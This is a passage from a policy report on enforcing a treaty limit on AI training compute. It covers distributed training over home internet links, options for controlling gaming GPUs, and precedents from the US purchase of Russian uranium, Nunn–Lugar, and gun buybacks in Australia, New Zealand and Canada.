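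*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the biggest of these runs, which used data-centre chips. Each group of B200s held a complete copy of the model and trained it alone for 20 minutes at a time. The groups then spent about 70 seconds exchanging their changes, compressed more than 146-fold, over links limited to 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. They therefore spent 94.5 percent of the time computing, compared with 82 percent for INTELLECT-1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1 percent, slightly above LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text.

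A large run of this kind can still produce a weak model. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from 2025, was also trained over the internet and used about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, more than INTELLECT-1 or Pluralis-8B. Lidin and colleagues measured its MMLU score at 24.2 percent, while random guessing would average 25 percent because each question has four possible answers.

Covenant's method is a poor fit for gaming cards because every group needs enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis-8B, the run that Avraham and colleagues describe, spread each copy over many homes instead:

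1. The organisers divided the model into seven stages, and each contributor's card held only one of them.
2. A coordinating program sent each batch of text through one card per stage, then sent the corrections back the same way.
3. The cards compressed the signals between stages about a hundredfold, so that they fitted through home connections.
4. Cards with the same stage averaged a small part of their parameters from time to time, in the background, so nobody had to wait for a full exchange after every step.

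The run lasted 40 days, during which cards joined 669 times and left 607 times. For the same nominal computing power, it processed 63 percent as much text as a central cluster of H100s would have. This figure isn't comparable with Covenant's 94.5 percent, which accounts only for time spent waiting for the network. The finished model came close to one trained centrally, so gaming cards on home connections can train a small language model.

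The Pluralis run was slow, however. It processed about 170,000 tokens a second, or 8.8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and by their estimate a cluster of that size could do almost twice as many operations a second. At their rate, the Pluralis contributors would have needed about three and a half years to reach the treaty's prohibited level of 10²⁴ operations. Around 1,200 contributors could reach it in a year if the system stayed as efficient at that size, but nobody has yet shown that it would.

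### Four places to draw the line

A government could include every graphics card, include only those above a certain speed, include only those that owners have gathered into clusters, or leave existing cards alone and watch for bulk purchases.

Including every card would cover the most computing power, but most of that power is in cards with 8 to 12 GB of memory that sit idle or run games. Officials would have to trace well over a hundred million of these cards, few of them registered, and enter the homes of owners who didn't cooperate. Many owners would refuse, as some gun owners have when governments tried to collect their weapons, and officials would have to spot fake cards. Gamers would see the loss as pointless, and the evidence from Pluralis-8B suggests they would mostly be right.

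Including only cards above a speed limit would reduce the number of owners to a few million. At launch prices, buying two to five million top cards would cost $3 billion to $10 billion, far less than the $28 billion it would take to replace the hardware in small AI clusters. But people can use slower cards instead. An RTX 5080 has a TPP of about 3,600, below the export limit of 4,800, yet two of them have a higher combined TPP than one RTX 5090. Manufacturers also design cards to fit the limit. After the 2023 export rules, Nvidia made a version of the RTX 4090 for China with 114 working processor blocks instead of 128, which brought its TPP down to about 4,700. A speed limit works tolerably well for exports because a government has to deal with only a few companies, but it would work much worse for cards that people already own.

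Counting only clusters targets the cards most useful for AI. It would cover the converted servers in China and any warehouse of gaming PCs, and it would affect almost no ordinary gamers once negotiators fixed the problem with shared buildings. Such clusters are also easier to find than equivalent H100 clusters, because gaming cards need nearly four times as much power for the same training speed. Enough RTX 4090s to match 2,000 H100s would draw 5.4 megawatts, compared with 1.4 for the H100s. But a cluster of 48 cards draws only about 22 kilowatts, which could easily pass for a small business's power use. A network like Pluralis would also be hard to detect from any one building's electricity use.

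Monitoring bulk sales is the cheapest option. Matching 2,000 H100s would take 12,000 RTX 4090s, and distributors already keep records of large orders. A duty to report these orders would hardly affect gamers, who rarely buy more than one or two cards at a time. It would miss second-hand cards, purchases split among many buyers, and clusters that already exist. It therefore works best alongside the cluster rule, as a warning that someone may be building a new cluster.

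### The case for leaving loose chips alone

Scher and colleagues choose a combination of this kind. Owners could keep sets of chips below the limit, provided they didn't network them into larger clusters, move them to avoid monitoring, or use them for forbidden training. Governments would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent and to detect new clusters. It is unclear from the draft whether the sales threshold applies to each chip or to the whole order. No current gaming card exceeds it alone, but an order of three RTX 4090s just would, measured by TPP.

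Scher and colleagues considered requiring people to register all such chips and sales. They decided against it because they expect few loose H100-class chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have listed the chips in large clusters, and because they expect whistleblowers to help reveal new clusters. Searches also get harder as clusters get smaller, and Scher and colleagues think finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult.

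Training over the internet weakens both reasons. Suppose twenty owners each keep 16 H100s, the most the draft allows without monitoring. Together they would have slightly more computing power than the Covenant run used on average. That run lasted about 80 days, judging by its settings. At the same pace, the twenty owners could reach 10²⁴ operations in five or six months. Each site would look lawful, and a technician at one of them might not know what the others were doing. The links between sites could be more than two hundred times slower than 25 gigabits a second, the speed at which the draft automatically treats separate machines as one cluster. The arrangement would still be illegal, because the draft also covers chips networked at any speed to work on a task together. But governments would have to discover the network before they could apply the rule.

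This is a good argument for tracking small sets of data-centre chips, but a much weaker one for collecting gaming cards. Replacing the twenty owners' H100s would take about 1,900 RTX 4090s by training speed, or 3,000 at the efficiency of the Pluralis run. A state or a large company could buy that many, but would probably keep them together, and the cluster rule would then apply. A network of volunteers would have to recruit hundreds of strangers without any of them telling the authorities.

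Open networks also have organisers whom governments can find. Pluralis contributors had to join through a central service that checked their hardware and issued digital credentials, and a public dashboard showed where in the world they were. The Covenant groups exchanged their work through Cloudflare, a commercial storage provider, and coordinated it on a public blockchain. Closing such services would stop a training run faster than visiting every contributor. A secret network could avoid the publicity but would still need a way to admit members and keep out saboteurs.

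The better way to deal with the twenty owners is to require registration, which Scher and colleagues left out, for every chip of at least one H100-equivalent. This would cover every B300 and every server-version (SXM) H100, including those in small clusters, but not today's gaming cards. The threshold may not exclude gaming cards for long. Measured by TPP, Nvidia's top gaming card improved 2.3-fold from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 4090, then by only 27 percent to the RTX 5090, which has 0.42 of an H100's TPP. Another 2.3-fold increase would bring the next card to 0.98.

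## What did the United States get by paying for Soviet weapons and uranium?

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium from Russia, provided that Russia first diluted it into fuel for nuclear power stations. The deal, later known as Megatons to Megawatts, ran for twenty years. The United States also paid to dismantle Soviet missiles, submarines and bombers under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. These are probably the closest precedents for a government that wants to buy dangerous hardware from a rival, and there are detailed records of what the money bought.

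### How the uranium agreement worked

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for power stations, or above 90 percent for weapons. Two months after the failed Moscow coup of August 1991, Thomas Neff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed turning Soviet warhead uranium into reactor fuel, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014). Russia was nearly bankrupt, and the initial aim, according to the NZ Herald, was to keep the uranium from terrorists and make sure Russia's nuclear workers got paid.

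Tenex, a trading company owned by the Russian state, sold the fuel. The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which then belonged to the American government, bought it and resold it to power companies. GAO's *Status of Transparency Measures for U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (1999), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the steps:

1. Russian weapons plants sent uranium parts in sealed containers to Seversk and to Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals. Workers there cut the parts into shavings and heated them to make an oxide.
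2. After the same two sites had removed impurities from the oxide, plants at Seversk and Krasnoyarsk combined it with fluorine to make uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated.
3. Three plants mixed this gas with a much larger quantity of uranium containing 1.5 percent uranium-235.
4. The plants loaded the product into cylinders, which went by rail to St Petersburg and by ship to the United States.

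The amount of weak uranium needed follows from counting the uranium-235. If one kilogram at 90 percent goes in with y kilograms at 1.5 percent, and the mixture has a share p, then:

0.90 + 0.015y = p × (1 + y), so y = (0.90 − p) ÷ (p − 0.015)

For fuel at 5 percent, y is about 24 kilograms. *Megatons to Megawatts*, published by USEC's successor, Centrus Energy, reports a total output of more than 14,000 tonnes of fuel. That is at least 28 kilograms for each kilogram of weapons uranium, which implies an average enrichment of about 4.7 percent or slightly less.

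Nobody can make a bomb from uranium that weak, but dilution doesn't undo all the earlier enrichment. By the standard formula for enrichment work, assuming waste with 0.3 percent uranium-235, raising fuel from 4.5 percent back to 90 takes less than a third of the work of starting from natural uranium. A country with enrichment plants could therefore reverse the dilution. The purchase was permanent because the fuel left Russia and American reactors used it up. Russia had its own right to visit American plants and check that nobody was turning the fuel back into weapons material.

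The last shipment arrived in December 2013. Over the course of the agreement, the fuel met about a third of American reactors' need for enrichment, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013), and it generated up to 10 percent of the country's electricity. Centrus puts the payments for enrichment at more than $8 billion and the programme's total value, including the natural uranium that Russia received in return, at more than $12 billion. The total value comes to about $24,000 per kilogram of weapons uranium. UPI's *Last of defused Russian nuclear bombs headed to U.S. energy plants* (2013) gives a higher figure, $17 billion, for the money that reached Russia's economy.

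Officials on both sides say the programme eliminated the equivalent of 20,000 warheads. The number comes from dividing 500 tonnes of uranium by 25 kilograms, the amount the Energy Department assumed for an average warhead, and nobody counted the warheads themselves.

### What the monitors could see

American monitors made their first checks at a Russian plant in February 1996, eight months after deliveries began. About a third of the fuel delivered by the end of 1998 had left plants before monitoring began there. The US government accepted this because it wanted the uranium out of Russia quickly.

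In October 1996 Russia agreed to stronger checks in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries. American monitors could then have the uranium's enrichment measured at several stages, and see where the sealed containers of weapons parts arrived. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) explains that uranium-235 emits gamma rays at a characteristic energy, and that in a large, uniform sample the rate of emission is proportional to the enrichment, so a portable detector could check material without anyone opening the container. Russian technicians operated the detectors while the Americans watched, because the Americans weren't certified to work in Russian plants.

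A second set of instruments, on the pipes at the mixing point, continuously recorded the enrichment and flow of uranium-235. They could show that weapons-grade material was going in and reactor fuel was coming out, even when no American was present. Russia delayed installing the first set for two years. In 1998 a Russian official said there were no specific plans for the other plants, although the Americans believed they had already won the right to put instruments there.

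The monitors were also limited to six visits a year to each plant, for five days at a time, with 30 working days' notice. One plant, at Novouralsk, had a permanent American office whose staff could go in daily. By the time deliveries were 95 percent complete, monitors had made 359 visits since 1995, according to a government release reprinted by Oak Ridge Today.

The agreement excluded Russia's four dismantling plants, so no American saw a warhead being dismantled. By contrast, foreign inspectors watched missiles being eliminated under the INF Treaty of 1987. Both governments also kept the shapes of weapon parts secret, so by 1999 the monitors still did not have permission to watch workers cut up the parts. The Energy Department suggested covering the parts with a shroud to hide their shapes. American officials told GAO that the instruments on the pipes could not show whether uranium had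 come from a weapon.

The measurements that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described in 2013 support only the conclusion that sealed containers from the dismantling sites held weapons-grade uranium. Russia could have sent spare parts and kept some warheads. The laboratory was more confident, writing that the monitoring had assured both governments that the uranium "did indeed come from dismantled weapons".

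How much this matters depends on the goal. American analysts believed that Russia had stopped making uranium for weapons in 1988, so every tonne diluted left Russia with a tonne less, whether or not it had ever been in a warhead. But the checks couldn't establish how many warheads Russia gave up, and they didn't measure what it kept. The same analysts estimated Russia's stock at 1,270 tonnes at the end of 1994, so the agreement covered about 39 percent of that estimate.

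A minor incident shows how commerce and verification became mixed. In 1997 American officials refused one cylinder of fuel because it didn't meet the agreement's requirements, but in February 1999 USEC paid Tenex for it under a separate commercial contract.

### Disputes over price

Buyers pay for reactor fuel in two parts. About a third of its value is the natural uranium that a producer would start from, and the rest is the work of enriching it. Under the original contract, USEC would pay for the enrichment within 60 days and for the natural uranium only after using or reselling it. In 1996 Congress, preparing to privatise USEC, changed the arrangement so that USEC paid cash only for the enrichment and gave Tenex an equivalent quantity of natural uranium to sell on its own account.

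Tenex could sell hardly any of the natural uranium. Quotas in the United States and trade restrictions in Europe kept most of it out, and the world price fell below the minimum Russia would accept. GAO's *Implications of the U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2000) records five delivery delays, three of which Tenex caused by stopping shipments over the unsold uranium. Congress rescued the agreement in October 1998 with $325 million, which the Energy Department used to buy the natural uranium from two years' deliveries. The department also promised to keep that uranium, and some of its own, off the market for ten years.

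The other delays were unrelated to the price. Some shipping cylinders were defective, and in 2000 a Swiss company's legal claim against Russia put the payments at risk of seizure. The President declared a national emergency to protect them. By the end of 1999 Russia had diluted about 19 tonnes less uranium than the contract required, a shortfall of a fifth. It made up part of this in early 2000.

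USEC became a private company in July 1998 and soon regretted its role as the government's agent, because the market price of enrichment had fallen below the fixed price it paid Tenex. It still made money, since its older contracts with power companies were at higher prices, but less than investors had expected. In 1999 it considered resigning unless it received $200 million. The Energy Secretary replied that its real need might be "much lower, or zero", and USEC stayed without the payment. GAO found that the government had no plan for replacing it.

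Privatisation had also given USEC a reason to act against the agreement. The government had transferred a large stock of natural uranium to the company, and the more of it USEC sold, the further the price fell and the less Russia could earn. American uranium producers complained too. Their output fell by 23 percent between 1995 and 1999, though the industry disagreed about how much of the decline USEC had caused.

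Power companies paid most of the bill, but the federal budget covered the $325 million and about $90 million spent or planned for monitoring between 1994 and 2001. USEC (2013) left out this spending when it announced the final shipment and said the programme had run "at no cost to taxpayers". The two sums equal roughly 3 percent of the programme's value, which is a low share for a disarmament programme. USEC filed for bankruptcy three months after the last delivery. Power Magazine's *GAO Has Legal Concerns With Uranium Transfers Between DOE and USEC* attributes the company's troubles to low prices, weak demand and a delayed project to build new centrifuges. The Office of Senator Markey's *Background and Excerpts from GAO Report* adds that it failed despite repeated government bailouts.

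A chip programme could easily repeat this mistake. Nvidia knows its customers and products better than any government, so officials might ask it to run a buyback. But Nvidia would profit whenever an owner spent the payment on a new Nvidia chip.

### What Nunn–Lugar paid for

Congress began the wider programme in November 1991, three months after the coup, by letting the Defense Department spend up to $400 million to help the Soviet Union and its successors destroy, transport and store weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015), senators feared that the weapons would be stolen or sold as the Soviet state fell apart. William Perry, a former defence secretary, later called the programme "defense by other means".

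The official record is the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013). The last column of this table compares its figures with the arsenal of about 1994:

| | Arsenal around 1994 | Removed by May 2013 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 57% |
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 63% |
| Silos for those missiles | 831 | 498 | 60% |
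| Mobile launchers | 442 | 197 | 45% |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 67% |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 | 100% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 74% |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 69% |

The scorecard reports higher percentages for several items, such as 82 percent for warheads, because it measures progress against targets for 2018. The warheads listed as "deactivated" had left active deployment, but Russia could keep them in storage. The missiles, silos and submarines were easier to verify because workers cut them up or blew them up.

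It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without American money. Arms control treaties already required Russia to eliminate many of the launchers. But Russia lacked the funds to do it quickly, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which had inherited large arsenals, gave up all their nuclear weapons. By 2013, spending on the programme and its offshoots, across all agencies and countries, had risen to about $1.65 billion a year. The Defense Department's share was about $8 billion over two decades.

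A 1992 agreement governing the aid in Russia gave American contractors legal protection and let the United States check that Russians were using the equipment as intended. But Russia withheld information about biological weapons sites and kept Americans out of many nuclear ones. American law also attached conditions to the aid, and the Congressional Research Service (2009) reports that analysts disagreed about the President's power to waive them.

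Two projects went badly wrong. In one, the United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant at Krasnoyarsk to dispose of liquid rocket fuel from scrapped missiles. In 2002 Russian officials disclosed that they had already used the fuel to launch commercial satellites, so there was none for the plant to process. The Pentagon's inspector general found that American officials had relied on Russian assurances and never obtained a binding commitment to deliver the fuel. Russia had sensibly put the fuel to a more profitable use. The United States had paid for a plant when it could have paid for each tonne of fuel delivered.

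The other was a fortified store at Mayak for plutonium from dismantled weapons. It cost the United States more than $300 million and opened in 2003, but Russia brought in no plutonium until 2006 and planned to use only a fraction of the space. GAO noted in 1999 that Russia hadn't accepted American proposals for confirming that the plutonium came from weapons. Construction had gone ahead anyway, which left the United States with little to bargain with.

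### Uranium from Kazakhstan

A much simpler purchase began in 1993, when the director of a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan, offered to sell about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to Andy Weber, a young American diplomat. According to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*, the uranium was meant for Soviet submarines and had been there since the submarine project ended in 1981, and Moscow had apparently forgotten about it.

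The National Security Archive's *Nunn-Lugar Revisited* (2014) describes Project Sapphire, the secret operation that followed. In November 1994 an American team took the uranium to Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives the amount as 581 kilograms and says that, according to Kazakhstan, Russia knew all about the project. Later accounts put the price at around $27 million in cash and aid, or about $46,000 per kilogram, nearly twice the price of the Russian uranium. PBS Frontline's *Project Sapphire* estimates that the material was enough for twenty-five bombs. The Americans later diluted it for civilian use under international safeguards, according to The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire*.

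The high price seems to have been worth paying. The plant had poor prospects of using the uranium, Kazakhstan didn't want to be a nuclear power, and a single shipment removed all the uranium from the country. The case also supports Krueger's idea of paying a large premium for chips that no authority can trace, since an offer of money can persuade people to hand over material missing from official records. But the director went to the Americans before any programme had advertised a price, and someone using hidden chips for forbidden training would have less reason to come forward than the director did.

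### How the work in Russia ended

The 1992 agreement expired in June 2013. American officials had proposed extending it largely unchanged, but Russia could now pay for the work itself and objected to giving foreigners access without receiving the same in return. Russia's defence ministry withdrew, which ended joint work on missiles and warhead security. A narrower agreement let the US Energy Department continue helping Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, protect its uranium and plutonium.

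That help soon ended too. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and relations collapsed. Roll Call (2015) reports that Russian officials told their American counterparts at a meeting in Moscow that Rosatom would accept no more help with security. An agreement signed on 16 December 2014 made this official, according to the Boston Globe account carried in Carnegie Endowment's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Alliance* (2015). Congress, also losing patience, voted that month to withhold $92.3 million for such work, according to the Arms Control Association. Some cooperation survived, such as returning Russian uranium from third countries, but in October 2016 Russia suspended a broader agreement on nuclear research, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016).

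The uranium deal finished on schedule, a year before the break with Rosatom. Both sides were still making money from it, and Tenex had already signed contracts to keep selling ordinary fuel to American power companies. The deal's results outlasted good relations between the two countries, because nobody could recover uranium that reactors had burned. The security work depended on Russia continuing to let Americans in, so a change in politics could stop it, and the same would be true of monitoring chips.

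### Would the same conditions hold for AI chips?

The uranium purchase succeeded partly because of four circumstances that the United States didn't create. Each is at best partly true of AI chips.

A single Russian ministry controlled the uranium, the plants and the company that sold the fuel, so one contract could cover all 500 tonnes. Ownership of AI chips is also fairly concentrated, with five American companies owning about 71 percent of the world's computing power. Governments could negotiate with those five, although the companies also have lenders, shareholders and customers with contracts. The remaining 29 percent has far more owners, in many countries. Small clusters are more like the uranium at Ust-Kamenogorsk, where the central authorities had lost track of the material and someone had to come forward.

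Russia also needed the money. About $600 million a year mattered a great deal to its nuclear industry in the 1990s, but the companies that own most AI chips are spending at a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres. The uranium deal's full $12 billion would cover about 2 percent of the cost of replacing the world's AI chips. A crash in demand for AI could change this by leaving indebted cloud companies with chips they couldn't rent out. A government that wanted to take advantage of a crash would need the money and legal powers ready in advance, because prices could recover, just as Russia's need for American aid passed within about twenty years.

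The third and most important circumstance was that Russia had stopped making uranium for weapons, so even a slow purchase could keep shrinking the stock. At its full rate, the agreement removed 30 tonnes a year, or 2.4 percent of the 1994 stock. The same share of today's AI chips would be about 780,000 H100-equivalents a year, while chipmakers added about 20 million in the year to mid-2026. A chip buyback at the pace of Megatons to Megawatts would not shrink the stock without a limit on production. Even with the uranium deal, there was pressure to pay for new output. In 2000, USEC tentatively agreed to buy newly produced enrichment from Russia's commercial plants as well, to make up for Russia's falling income.

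Finally, power companies bought the diluted uranium for fuel, and their payments covered nearly the whole cost. A shredded chip is worth only the metals in it, so taxpayers or the AI industry would have to pay for its destruction. The closest equivalent to diluted uranium would be a chip altered so that it could no longer help train a dangerous model but could still do useful work.

### Can anything dilute a chip?

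Diluting the uranium ends its military use but preserves its civilian use. Reversing the dilution takes an enrichment plant, which is expensive and hard to hide. Outsiders can check the dilution with a detector on a pipe.

Removing the fast links between chips is the most plausible way to imitate this, because training a large model depends on them. Without these links, an H100 would exchange data no faster than an RTX 5090 gaming card. But its owner could still use it for scientific calculations that need only one chip, or to run small and medium models, since a single H100 has just enough memory to hold a trained model of about 72 billion parameters stored at one byte each.

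Weakening the links between chips did not prevent a large training run in China. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia made a version of the H100 for China, the H800, with links of 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of them to train its V3 model in 2024. By the usual rule, counting only the parameters that the model uses for each token, that run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Cutting the links completely would hinder training much more, but the Pluralis run worked over home internet connections.

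The cut would also damage civilian work. Companies run their largest models across many chips, which exchange data for every token they produce. Owners of the newest hardware, much of which Nvidia sells as racks of 72 linked chips, would lose a large part of what they had paid for. Diluting the uranium, by contrast, did not harm its civilian users, because their reactors needed low-enriched uranium anyway.

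Reversal would also be easier. In a typical eight-chip H100 server, the links run through separate switch chips on a shared circuit board. Technicians could remove the switches, but an owner could move the H100s to an intact board, much as Chinese workshops have moved gaming processors to new boards. Cuts to the connections inside the processor would be far harder to repair. Manufacturers blow tiny fuses to disable faulty circuits while making a chip, but a government couldn't count on doing the same to chips already sold unless the maker had provided a way.

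Software limits would be cheaper but even less secure. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards that ran at about half speed when they detected a common form of cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and by 2022 miners had software that restored full speed on most of the others. AI developers would have at least as much reason as miners to remove limits from their chips.

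A government that had already decided to leave some chips in private hands might still benefit from weakening their links. This would make large training runs slower and more expensive, and inspectors could test a link's speed in minutes. But the altered chips would need the same registration and monitoring as before, because enough of them could still train a forbidden model. Diluted uranium in a reactor needed far less monitoring, since nobody could use it in a bomb without enriching it again.

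## What did Australia's compulsory gun buyback achieve?

The uranium deal had a single seller, whereas a programme that collected chips from small clusters would have to deal with thousands of owners. Governments have faced this problem with guns. In 1996, Australia banned a class of guns and required owners to hand them in for payment. New Zealand and Canada later tried similar programmes with worse records to work from.

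### The ban and the price list

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, ministers from the federal government and every state and territory approved the National Firearms Agreement. They had discussed most of its measures in 1987, 1990 and 1991 without agreeing on them, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997).

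The agreement banned semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and pump-action shotguns, with exceptions for some farmers and official users. It also stopped imports of these guns. Anyone who owned another kind of gun now needed a licence, a good reason for having it, and safe storage. In most states, owners of banned guns could hand them in for payment from October 1996 to September 1997 without being prosecuted.

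Officials compiled a price list of about 340 new and used models from magazine advertisements, importers' recommended prices and the advice of leading retailers. They used values from March 1996, the month before the massacre. The same list applied across the country so that owners wouldn't take their guns to the state that paid most. Independent valuers priced guns worth more than A$2,500. In a survey by the main shooters' association, about two-thirds of the members who gave an opinion were satisfied with what they received.

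The money for the buyback came from a one-year increase of 0.2 percentage points in the Medicare levy, an income tax that helps pay for health care. The increase was meant to raise about A$500 million. Owners handed in about 640,000 guns and received A$304 million, an average of A$475 per gun including accessories. Running the scheme cost another A$57 million, and advertising it cost A$4 million.

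The price list covered only the newly banned guns, but people also brought in machine guns, grenade launchers and other weapons that had been illegal for years. An official told the states that the federal government would pay for these too, without checking whether the law allowed it. The Northern Territory then paid about A$20,000 each for wartime aircraft cannon, while Queensland paid about A$2,500 for the same type. Parts had no national price list either, and one Tasmanian dealer claimed about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts. The Australian National Audit Office estimated that at least A$7.5 million went on weapons and parts outside the original law, and Parliament had to amend the law afterwards.

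Police melted the guns down. In the Australian Capital Territory, the small area around Canberra, auditors tried to trace about 3,350 surrendered guns through the paperwork. The records did not clearly show that 76 of them, about 2 percent, had gone for destruction. The auditors eventually accounted for all 76 and found no fraud, though one gun was still in the police registry because of a clerical error.

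### How many of the banned guns came in?

Several states had no gun register before 1996, so nobody knew how many guns the ban covered. The states' rough guesses added up to 1.5 million, which would mean the buyback collected 43 percent of the banned guns. Other estimates go as high as 80 percent.

A telephone survey in mid-1997 suggested higher compliance. It implied that 650,000 people had owned a banned gun at the start and that only 27 percent still had one. But it also implied that about 480,000 people had given up all their banned guns by then, when police had collected only about 450,000 guns. Some of those people may have shared a gun or disposed of it in another way. Others may not have wanted to tell a stranger that they still owned an illegal weapon.

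The Capital Territory had a register, so its result is much clearer. Owners gave up 96 percent of the roughly 3,800 registered banned guns, leaving 144 outstanding at the end. The territory collected 5,380 banned guns in total, about 1,700 more than the number of surrendered registered guns. Some of the extra guns may have come from elsewhere, but the surplus suggests that even a good register missed many. The 96 percent therefore applies only to guns the police already knew about.

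After South Australia collected 52,365 guns, its police spent two years looking for the rest and gave up with hundreds still in circulation, according to The Advertiser's *End to Gun Buyback Chase* (1999). The number left nationwide was probably far higher. *Firearms-Control Legislation and Policy* (Buchanan, 2013) cites a police intelligence estimate that Australia had at least 260,000 illicit guns, and that owners had failed to surrender or register 44 percent of them (about 114,000) after Port Arthur. Some of these were types that owners could have kept legally by registering them.

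The buyback changed the types of guns Australians own much more than the number, since Australians also bought other guns. Predavec, Grundy and Campbell (2025), in *Australian gun control*, found that the country had more guns than ever and still lacked a national register. The Department of Home Affairs' *Record number of firearms in Australia show need for gun reform laws* gives a total of 4.1 million, compared with a common estimate of 3.2 million at the time of Port Arthur. The ban on semi-automatics has lasted, and there are fewer guns per person because the population has grown faster than the number of guns.

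### Did fewer people die?

Gun deaths fell after 1996, but they were already falling. Reuter and Mouzos (2003), in *Australia*, note that gun suicides had declined for ten years before the Port Arthur massacre. Researchers therefore had to estimate what would have happened without the new laws, and they used different methods.

In 2006, using deaths up to 2003, Simon Chapman's team at the University of Sydney reported that gun suicides were clearly falling faster than before the gun laws. Gun homicides also seemed to be falling faster, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. In the team's second study, published in 2016 and summarised in the University of Sydney's *3 facts about gun laws in Australia* (2017), gun deaths fell by 3 percent a year from 1979 to 1996 and by 4.9 percent a year from 1997 to 2013. But suicides and homicides without guns, which had been rising, also began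 to fall, so the team concluded that they couldn't tell whether the gun laws had caused the change.

Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran, in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, used data from before the ban to forecast deaths up to 2004, then compared the forecast with what happened. Gun suicides were significantly below the forecast, but homicides and accidental deaths were not. Wang-Sheng Lee and Sandy Suardi, in *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths*, searched the whole data series for a break in the pattern, without assuming that one came in 1996. They concluded that the laws had no large effect on gun homicide or suicide. This method can easily miss a gradual change, and the buyback took a year.

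In a 2010 paper, the economists Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill found the largest effect of any study. They compared states by the number of guns handed in per person. Gun suicides fell further where people handed in more guns, and Leigh and Neill estimated an overall drop of almost 80 percent. Their estimate for homicide was about as large but much less certain. Comparing states helps rule out causes that affected the whole country equally, such as a better economy. But Australia has only eight states and territories, so one or two small ones can change the result.

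Any effect on gun homicides is especially hard to detect because there were so few of them. In 1993 Australia had 64 gun homicides and 435 gun suicides. At that rate, there would be 320 gun homicides in five years. If they happened independently, chance alone would typically move that total by about 18 either way, and the difference between two such totals by about 25. A researcher comparing the five years before the ban with the five years after would need to see a fall of about 50 deaths, or 16 percent, to be reasonably sure it wasn't due to chance. Reuter and Mouzos point out that criminals had seldom used the banned types of gun, so even a perfect buyback might not have reduced homicides by that much.

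The ban was mainly meant to stop mass shootings. Chapman's team counted 13 in the 18 years up to and including Port Arthur, and none in the following two decades. If shootings had continued randomly at the old rate, the chance of a gap that long would have been less than one in a million. But the old rate probably overstates how many shootings would have happened without the ban. Mass shootings can inspire others, and governments passed the law after an unusually bad run, when a quieter period was likely anyway. New Zealand kept similar guns legal and had no comparable attack between 1997 and 2019.

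Ramchand and Saunders reviewed all this work for RAND, an American research institute, in *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia on Suicide*. They judge that the strongest evidence is consistent with the agreement having reduced gun suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, but they don't rule out other causes. Their judgment seems about right, though nobody can separate the effect of buying the guns from that of the licensing, registration and storage rules introduced at the same time.

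### New Zealand and Canada

New Zealand banned most semi-automatic guns after a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in March 2019. Owners handed in 61,332 guns. COLFO, a gun owners' lobby that opposed the scheme, cites the official estimate that the country had between 55,000 and 240,000 banned guns before the buyback, so the police collected between a quarter and nearly all of them. New Zealand's Auditor-General said in 2020 that it was too difficult to tell how effective the scheme had been without a better estimate, according to Newstalk ZB's *Auditor-General report shows gun buyback admin costs nearly double estimate*.

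Better figures might have been possible. National, then the main opposition party, complained in *Gun buyback scheme not worth the money spent* that customs and police had both recorded legal imports, but in different ways, and that police never reconciled the two sets of records. According to ACT, another party that opposed the buyback, owners had by then received NZ$104 million and administration was expected to cost NZ$35 million. The original administration budget was NZ$18 million.

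Canada's programme has been much slower. The government banned about 1,500 models of what it calls assault-style firearms in May 2020 and later extended the ban to about 2,500, but individual owners could not apply for payment until January 2026. Applying was voluntary, but everyone with a banned gun had to dispose of it or permanently disable it by the end of an amnesty, according to Public Safety Canada's *Government of Canada opens the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program* (2026).

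Canada's government had set aside money for 136,000 guns from individuals. With a week to go, owners had declared just over 51,000, according to Bronskill (2026), in *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close*. The total reached 68,793 by June. That was 41 percent of the 166,555 banned guns that individuals had owned, according to a government estimate to Parliament quoted in *Liberal gun ‘buyback’ hits roadblock* by Juno News, an outlet hostile to the programme. The gun-law critic Gary Mauser, in *Ottawa is spending billions to disarm law-abiding Canadians*, puts the number owned at up to 500,000 but names no source. At 500,000, the share declared would be 14 percent.

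The estimate for businesses was even less reliable. The government put the total for businesses and individuals together at about 180,000 guns, which leaves about 13,400 for businesses. Businesses claimed payment for 74,073, more than five times as many.

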